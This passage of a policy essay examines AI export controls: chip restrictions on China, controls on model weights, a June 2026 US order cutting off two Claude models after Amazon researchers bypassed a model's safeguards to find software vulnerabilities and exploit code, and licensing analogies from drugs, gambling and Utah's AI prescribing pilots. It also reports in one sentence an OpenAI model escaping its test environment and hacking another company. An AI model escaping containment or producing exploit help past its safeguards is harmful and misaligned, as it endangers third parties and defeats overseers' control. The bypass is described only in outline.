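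The bill has not become law, but part of what it aims to do may still pass in the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding three chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, contains language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, as Faisal reports. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, but neither chamber had voted on the final text.

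The Remote Access Security Act would go much further than the November rule. Its sponsors talk mainly about chips, but Latham & Watkins point out that its wording could cover many other items, including software on an American server. BIS might therefore be able to use the law to require licences for access to hosted AI models. The Senate version lists examples of risks, including training models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A clear law would at least let providers know which foreign customers need a licence, but it would also give the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over online services that people around the world use every day.

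### Whether the chip controls slowed China

One argument that the controls worked is that Chinese companies have tried hard to get around them. They would not pay smugglers or rent servers in Malaysia if they could get equally good chips at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is only slightly more than the median estimate of how many Nvidia chips smugglers brought into China in 2024, and Huawei's chips were generally less capable.

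The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy an inferior domestic chip and rewrite its software. That changed when its supply of Nvidia chips became unreliable. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and called the controls a failure that had spurred on Chinese competitors. Nvidia has an interest in this argument, but the fall in its share shows that Chinese buyers switched.

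Critics also argue that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, and often cite V3 as proof. This is harder to establish, because every AI company wants to use fewer chips. China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips predates the controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a priority in its 2015 industrial plan. The controls may have accelerated this drive, but no one knows by how much.

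The two cases are compatible, because controls can reduce China's computing power now and increase it later. Suppose that without controls China would import 90 units of computing power a year and make 10 itself, with domestic output growing by 20% a year. Controls cut imports to 40 units but raise the growth of domestic output to 50%. China then adds less computing power each year than it would have without controls for the first five years, adds more from the sixth, and makes up the accumulated shortfall in the ninth. If controls raise growth only to 30%, China doesn't start adding more each year until the tenth. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement is largely about what the real ones are and how much the next few years matter. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030 will accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 in exchange for limiting China's computing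 power now.

The evidence that the controls reduced China's supply of computing power is stronger than the evidence that they held back its models. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Without the controls, they might have been level or ahead.

### Controls on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control AI models directly. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Few if any models had reached that level at the time.

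BIS excluded open-weight models from the control, along with any closed model less capable than the best open one. It saw no point in requiring a license to export a model's weights when anyone could download a model just as good. The control would therefore have applied to each closed model only until an open-weight model caught up.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, mainly because the rule capped the number of chips that most countries could buy. The control on model weights was dropped along with the rest of the rule, and BIS formally removed it in its November 2026 rule.

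The control on weights therefore failed for lack of political support at home and abroad, before anyone could see whether it would have worked. The earlier records suggest what it would have faced:

| | Encryption software | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bulk | None | About 130 kg for a server with eight chips | None |
| Suppliers | Hundreds by 1999 | One dominant designer and one main manufacturer | A few leading companies, with open-weight developers months behind |
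| Allied agreement | Partial, with exemptions | Partial, through Dutch and Japanese controls on machines | None, and allies objected to the 2025 rule |
| Making another copy | Minutes, at almost no cost | Months, in one of the world's most advanced factories | Hours, at almost no cost |

Weights look much more like encryption software than like chips. One important difference is that the companies with the best closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, want to keep their weights secret, whereas Netscape wanted to sell strong encryption abroad and lobbied against the rules that stopped it. A licence requirement for closed weights would mostly reinforce what the companies already do, and would matter mainly when they store the weights in foreign data centres.

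China has proposed a similar control. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need an export licence, including some large models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

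Both governments thus chose to control the model file and let the company that hosts the model control its use. This makes sense if the aim is to keep control of a technology, because a host can cut off a customer but can't recall a file. It does little to prevent misuse, however. Under the Chinese draft, a fraudster abroad could use a restricted model through its website, and only the company's own checks could stop them.

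The draft could still greatly affect restrictions elsewhere, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, which are the main substitutes for the American models that excluded users can't get. If Beijing refused licences for future releases, those users would have fewer alternatives, and American restrictions would prevent more harm even if their checks stayed the same. Beijing doesn't seem to be planning this, since under the draft open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But licensing would still let the government block a release before anyone had copied the model.

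## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the United States used export law to restrict access to a hosted model for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

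### From launch to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. A week earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and faced criminal and civil penalties for not complying. The letter was an "is informed" letter, the private notice that BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company.

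The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. That evening the company disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for listed organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both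 models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic could tell roughly where its users were, but not what nationality they were. A network address in Boston may belong to an American, a French student or an Indian engineer on a work visa. Phone numbers and payment cards don't help, because foreign residents usually have American ones.

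Suppose Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for a million users in the United States, and the order applied to 5% of them. A location check would have admitted all 50,000 of those foreign nationals. An identity check that caught 99% of them would still have admitted 500, and each of those could have been a violation that led to prosecution. Wrongly refusing an American would have cost Anthropic a little revenue. Anthropic had no check ready, so the safest course was to refuse everyone.

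Business customers made the problem harder. Their software sends requests from a company server, and some buy Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic would have needed each customer to check the nationality of its staff and of the users of any app it had built on the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

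This explains the first night better than the following two weeks. Some employers already check nationality because they handle controlled technology, and Anthropic could have asked them to certify their staff. Around 18 June there were reports that the models had returned with nationality checks, but Tech Jack Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) found that Anthropic had not announced this.

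Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It gave American customers a reason to complain to their government, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic chose it for that purpose.

Under the arrangement of 26 June, the government stopped using nationality as the test for access to Mythos 5 and instead used a list of organisations. A Canadian engineer at a listed company could use the model again. Anthropic only had to check whether an organisation was on the list, much as it already did for Glasswing.

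### Who counted as foreign

News reports differed on whether the order covered green card holders, who are permanent residents but not citizens. Fortune (2026) wrote that it applied to Anthropic's "non-citizen employees", which would include them.

Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person". The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* defines it with the same exceptions as the deemed-export rule, including those for permanent residents and protected people. Protected people include refugees and people with asylum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Within the United States, the order therefore barred people on student, work or tourist visas but not green-card holders.

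A company is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there, regardless of who owns it. The American subsidiary of a Chinese company could therefore fall outside the definition, even though Anthropic's own ownership rule bars it from using Claude.

The order also restricted where the models could be used, because it required a licence for exports to any destination. If using a model counts as exporting it, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve an American citizen on holiday in Paris.

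### The bypass and the government's concern

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

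If these results are right, barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 could prevent almost none of the harm from what Amazon had found. An excluded user could download Kimi K2.7 and get the same help, so *r* in the formula for harm averted would be close to 1.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Its 12 June statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and the company did not acknowledge the exploit code until 30 June. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

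The government worried about more than those few flaws. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, a broader bypass could have given the public access to hacking capabilities far beyond those of Opus 4.8. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP.

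An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). An agency that knows its systems are weak has good reason to keep a new hacking tool from attackers while it fixes those systems. But the shutdown took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it for defence.

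The two sides gave different accounts of the release. According to Dawn, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 beforehand. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried to get the company to pause. Both accounts could be true if they described different officials, or if Amazon's report changed the government's mind after the launch.

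A nationality restriction is a poor response to a bypass, which works equally well for an American criminal and a Russian spy. The order would have left the criminal with access while excluding a security researcher in Toronto. It better addressed the fear of foreign intelligence services, although they are among the users most able to pose as Americans. Lutnick was using a power over exports, not over unsafe products, which probably explains why the order targeted foreigners.

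The Cato Institute objected that other companies' models also had advanced hacking abilities, so a consistent policy would have restricted those too. Some people suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation. Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

Two weeks later, however, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was the only target, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

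### Is answering a prompt an export?

As applied to ordinary users, the order was lawful only if export law covered the models, the provisions Lutnick cited permitted a worldwide restriction, and letting someone use a model counted as exporting it.

**Whether export law covers the models.** The law applies to goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that if the letter treats the model itself, and not just its weights or source code, as technology, the letter is the first to do so. The letter did not name any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. The regulation's definition of technology mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

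Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this exemption "a plausible out", but Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 without giving anyone the software.

**Whether the cited provisions allow a worldwide restriction.** Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. A risk involving Russian military intelligence does not seem to justify requiring a licence for a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract.

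Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of a 2018 law, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had apparently never used this power before. In the U.S. House of Representatives' letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same section.

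Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). That answers the question for ordinary "is informed" letters, but not necessarily for § 4817, which has its own procedure.

Whether using a model counts as exporting it is the most doubtful of the three. The U.S. Code defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border.

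BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. The bill is some evidence that BIS lacks that power now, since Congress would otherwise have less reason to consider it. This evidence is not decisive, because legislators sometimes propose a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

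Harvard Law Review compares a hosted model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Releasing controlled source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. By the same reasoning, letting someone use a model should not count as a release just because they might be able to copy the model from its answers.

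The comparison works only for users inside the United States. Sending controlled software in either form abroad can be an export, so for users abroad the argument depends on the model staying on Anthropic's servers.

Distillation may be the government's best defense of the order, because a large enough campaign may transfer much of a model's ability to another model. That is a reason to limit bulk use, but it doesn't justify barring a foreign tourist in Chicago from asking Fable 5 about restaurants.

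Rozenshtein considers another theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's answer rather than the model. If an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, giving it to a foreign person could be an export. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and most answers have nothing to do with hacking.

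To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

| What the government might control | Whom the control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | The letter did not identify any |
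| All use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had treated remote use as outside export control |

Controlling the weights fits export law best, but Rozenshtein points out that it could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

Other laws might not have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, according to the Harvard Law Review. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds. Every developer would then know which models the control covered, and it would not depend on a private letter to one company.

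No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The company relied on Anthropic's models and had Canadian developers working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

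Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### What the shutdown cost

Legion claimed in a lawsuit that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". No one appears to have published an estimate of the total cost. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors, so most probably lost less than Italian developers did when their country blocked ChatGPT in 2023. But a company that had built a product around Fable 5 had to move it to another model without warning.

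The shutdown also interrupted safety work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, The Next Web reported. The European Union received an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

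Some of the cost may come later, if customers choose suppliers they think are less likely to be cut off. In August, five U.S. senators warned that unpredictable restrictions would push companies and governments towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the order. The timing alone doesn't show that the order caused the rise, since Chinese labs were also releasing strong new models that month.

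### If the checks had been ready

Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans if, before the order came, it had verified users' legal status, recorded the result with each account and had business customers certify their staff. On 12 June it could then have refused only the people whose status it had not confirmed.

Such a system takes time to build. If, to use invented numbers, Anthropic had 50 million American users and could verify half a million a day, a project that began on the evening of 12 June would have finished around 20 September. A provider therefore can't wait for an order before starting this work. Many users might also refuse to hand over a passport to use a chatbot, and Anthropic would have had to exclude them.

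Preparation would have prevented much of the overblocking of Americans, but allied defenders and other foreign users with legitimate work would still have lost access. Preparation might also have prolonged the restriction. The government had reason to settle quickly because American companies and agencies had lost the models too. There would have been less pressure at home to restore access if only foreigners had lost it.

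No one yet knows whether a prepared restriction would have contained any harm, or how many attackers would have switched to another model. Anthropic never ran nationality checks on Fable 5's users, so there are no figures for how many foreign nationals would have got past them or how many Americans would have been wrongly refused. The list of approved organisations for Mythos 5 offers little evidence because it was in force for only four days before Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether.

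### What changed afterwards

Anthropic revised its policy in June to allow checks of identity documents and faces. Techzine suggested the company might be preparing to restore the two models. But an Anthropic engineer said the change affected only a small subset of users and was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to Gizmodo. Anthropic announced no general nationality check when Fable 5 returned, so a second order that week would probably have caused another shutdown.

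Anthropic made larger changes to its work with the government. It promised to give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for testing, and tell the agencies quickly about serious bypasses. In July it added a hacking classifier to Fable 5 that was meant to block the bypass Amazon had found.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The proposed score has four parts:

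- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have given the company and the government something more specific to argue about on 12 June. The government would still need its own testers, because a company has an interest in giving low scores to bypasses of its own models.

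The department could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke the commitments recorded in Lutnick's letter of 30 June or "should circumstances change". Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

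That power affects other companies too. The executive order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at [its] disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI called its limited release of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Mayer Brown reported this without naming the company.

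Allied governments learned that Washington could cut off their access at short notice. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. At the G7 summit in France that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models. Chatham House warned that such a scheme could increase fears of a security gap between countries inside and outside it.

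Semafor reported that the United States had objected to an earlier release of Mythos to organisations it considered too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

Members of Congress from both parties objected more to how the government had acted than to the idea that it might restrict a model. In the House letter of 18 June, members asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested comparable models, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a law with a fair and transparent process.

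One of the letter's signatories, Ted Lieu, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. They were responding to a different incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked another company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

On 3 August the five senators asked the administration to explain, within 30 days, when it would restrict a model, under which law, and how a company could submit evidence or appeal. They also asked how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who posed no security risk.

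## What licensing regimes show

Most licensing laws settle questions like the senators' in advance. They set conditions, allow anyone who meets them to get a license, and let the authority revoke one holder's license without stopping everyone else.

A *product licence* approves the thing itself, as when a drug regulator lets a company sell a new medicine. A *user licence* approves a person or organisation, such as a doctor or a casino. A *single-use licence* approves one occasion, as a prescription does. For AI, a government could approve a model, a hospital that wants to use it, or a particular task.

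Border controls, such as country blocks and many export licences, depend mostly on where something is going or whether someone is foreign. People in the wrong country can do little about that, whereas those who lack a licence can train, take out insurance or submit to inspection to qualify for one. But licensing requires the authority to examine applicants and keep monitoring them after it approves them.

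### A drug with a licence for every refill

Isotretinoin is a very effective treatment for severe acne, but it can cause severe birth defects if a patient takes it while pregnant. Since 2006 patients in the United States have been able to get it only through a programme called iPLEDGE. The programme covers every approved version of the drug, so patients can't avoid it by changing brands.

Wholesalers, pharmacies, prescribers and patients must all register with iPLEDGE. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* describes the monthly routine for female patients. The doctor confirms that the patient has had counselling, is using two forms of contraception and has had a negative pregnancy test. The patient separately confirms the two forms of contraception within seven days of the test. The pharmacy can get authorisation to dispense that month's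 pills only after both confirmations. In effect, iPLEDGE adds a user licence and a single-use licence to the drug's ordinary approval.

Pregnancies still happen. More than 4,600 were reported between 2006 and 2017, according to *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*. The rate peaked at 0.65% in the first year and then stayed between 0.3% and 0.5% a year.

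Judging the programme would require knowing how many pregnancies there would have been without it. Researchers have instead compared iPLEDGE with SMART, the less strict programme it replaced, and reviews of their work disagree. The European compliance study concludes that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce fetal exposure compared with SMART. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* reports a significant reduction, citing a study of patients of the Californian health system Kaiser Permanente from 2004 to 2008.

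The Kaiser study had only 29 fetal exposures in 9,912 courses of treatment, so it could have detected only a large difference. If each programme had covered half the courses, the difference would have been statistically significant only with a split of about 21 exposures under SMART and 8 under iPLEDGE. A reduction of a quarter would matter a good deal to families, but the study would probably not have detected it.

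Canada's pregnancy prevention programme is voluntary, so it provides another comparison. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* describes a study of 59,271 female patients in four provinces that found 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users during treatment, depending on how pregnancy was defined. The usual iPLEDGE rate is equivalent to 3 to 5 per 1,000. The Canadian researchers searched health records, while the American figures depend on people reporting pregnancies, so iPLEDGE may miss more of them. Still, the comparison shows no sign of a large benefit from checking every refill.

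This may be because the central database can show that two people entered matching answers, but not what the patient does at home. A patient can name two forms of contraception and use neither. The pregnancy test does provide a real check, but it can detect a pregnancy only after it has begun.

### Patients who went without

The drawbacks of iPLEDGE are easier to see. *Competencies and clinical guidelines for managing acne with isotretinoin in general practice*, a review, finds that the most common reasons for starting isotretinoin late or stopping early in the United States relate to the programme's rules. The study of race and sex found that non-white patients were more likely to have their treatment interrupted or ended early. Delaying treatment can leave patients with severe acne permanently scarred.

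Some of the rules applied to people who could not cause the harm. Men had to register, and their doctors had to document counselling every month. In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved changes that require this counselling only at enrolment for patients who can't get pregnant. According to FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, the changes also let doctors accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has started. They end a waiting period of up to 19 days for patients who missed their first seven-day window to collect the drug. FDA (2026) later moved the start date from August to 15 November 2026 to allow more testing of the computer system.

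The regulator had reason to be careful, because when the programme moved to a new platform in December 2021, many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in. Pharmacies could not dispense the drug without an authorisation, so patients with valid prescriptions went without treatment. A month later the manufacturers reported that most users had access again, but the FDA said a significant amount of work remained.

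A provider that checks every AI request against one central register would run the same risk. The register makes the check hard to evade, but if the register fails, everyone loses access at once.

### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but illegal laboratories can also use it to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, US federal law has required shops to keep it behind the counter, limit how much each customer buys, check identification and record the sale. Oregon began requiring a prescription that year, and Mississippi did so in 2010.

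These rules target an unusually local harm. A small methamphetamine laboratory can explode, burn the people inside and contaminate the building for later tenants. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *State Approaches Taken to Control Access to Key Methamphetamine Ingredient* (2013) that laboratory incidents had fallen in both states after they required prescriptions. Oregon's had fallen by more than 90% from their 2004 peak. The prescription rule can account for only part of that decline, because incidents were already falling before it and also fell in neighbouring states.

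Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that restricted over-the-counter sales of pseudoephedrine at different times. They estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but found no matching fall in use of the drug. Large producers in Mexico already supplied much of the American market and could replace what the small laboratories no longer made. When Mexico banned most uses of pseudoephedrine around 2008, these producers switched to a method that didn't need it.

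American deaths from overdoses involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2010 to more than 16,000 in 2019. Many of these people had also taken opioids. The pseudoephedrine rules did not cause the increase, but they did not prevent it either. In the formula for harm averted, *r* was low for explosions in home meth labs and close to 1 for drug use.

An earlier episode shows that cutting off a concentrated supply can have a large but temporary effect. In 1995 federal agents shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions fell by half. The price was back to normal within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months. A provider that restricts a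 model gains a similar temporary benefit, which lasts until its rivals catch up.

People with colds in Oregon and Mississippi had to see a doctor for a medicine that other Americans could buy from a pharmacist. Both states dropped the prescription requirement at the start of 2022.

### Betting apps and state lines

Online gambling companies in the United States need a licence from each state where they take bets, and they must refuse bets from anyone outside that state. A New Yorker may bet with a New Jersey licence-holder while visiting Newark, but not from home. The 2006 federal law on internet gambling calls for states that allow such bets to require age and location checks.

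The betting app checks location more strictly than most chatbots do. It combines satellite positioning with nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts, and it looks for software that could disguise the user's location or let someone else control the device. It repeats the check during play, more often near a state line. If the app can't establish where the customer is, it doesn't accept the bet. When New Jersey opened its market in November 2013, this rule blocked some customers who were inside the state.

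State gambling regulators generally require an independent laboratory to test the geolocation system before launch. Operators keep records of the location checks, which inspectors can compare with the bets. A company that accepted bets from the wrong state could be fined or lose its licence, so a company with a valuable licence has good reason to refuse a customer whose location is in doubt.

But the regulator's rules apply only to companies that want a licence. The American Gaming Association, which represents licensed casinos, estimated in *Sizing the Illegal and Unregulated Gaming Markets in the United States* (2022) that Americans bet about $64 billion a year with illegal bookmakers and offshore sites. With about $100 billion in legal bets expected that year, the illegal share was nearly 40%. For online slot machines and table games, the association estimated illegal revenue at $13.5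 billion, compared with about $5 billion for licensed sites.

The association has an interest in making illegal competition look large, and the estimates rely on surveys about an activity people may not report accurately. Still, the difference between the two markets is informative. Only six states had licensed online casinos in 2022, while many more had licensed online sports betting. Where there was no licensed site, the unlicensed ones faced little competition. A location check can keep nearly all out-of-state players off licensed sites and still have no effect on an unlicensed site in the Caribbean.

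### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah has begun to treat AI systems somewhat like trainee practitioners. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that relaxes a state rule for a company's product while the office monitors the results. The profession's regulator must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company, one described product and one set of tasks. It lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, and the state can end it at any time for any reason.

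The first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals for chronic conditions. The AI can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. In the first phase, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later phases rely on reviewing renewals afterward, and then on reviewing random samples.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, doctors did not at first approve about six or seven recommended renewals, usually because they wanted more information, and considered about nine referrals unnecessary.

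A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The second review could not lower the agreement rate, because it covered only renewals the first doctor had disputed. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the figures measure agreement with doctors rather than patients' health. The state has begun an independent review.

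The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents in about three months. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

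The pass mark varies between pilots. Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's 91% is well below both thresholds, but the figures are hard to compare because the pilots cover different drugs and count disagreements differently.

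### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI to start treatment as well as continue it. In this pilot, Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face and a questionnaire, and can prescribe from a short list of creams and gels for mild or moderate acne. It must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, the drug with the strictest controls.

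| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription beforehand |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | After that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or referral |

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reported this description from the company, and the state's account is similar. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different timetable, with one doctor approving prescriptions at first, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027.

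To move up a stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The requirement for no serious events is less demanding than it sounds. If 100 patients pass without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%. That may be enough for an acne cream, whose worst effects are usually mild, but 500 patients are far too few for a drug that kills one patient in 1,000.

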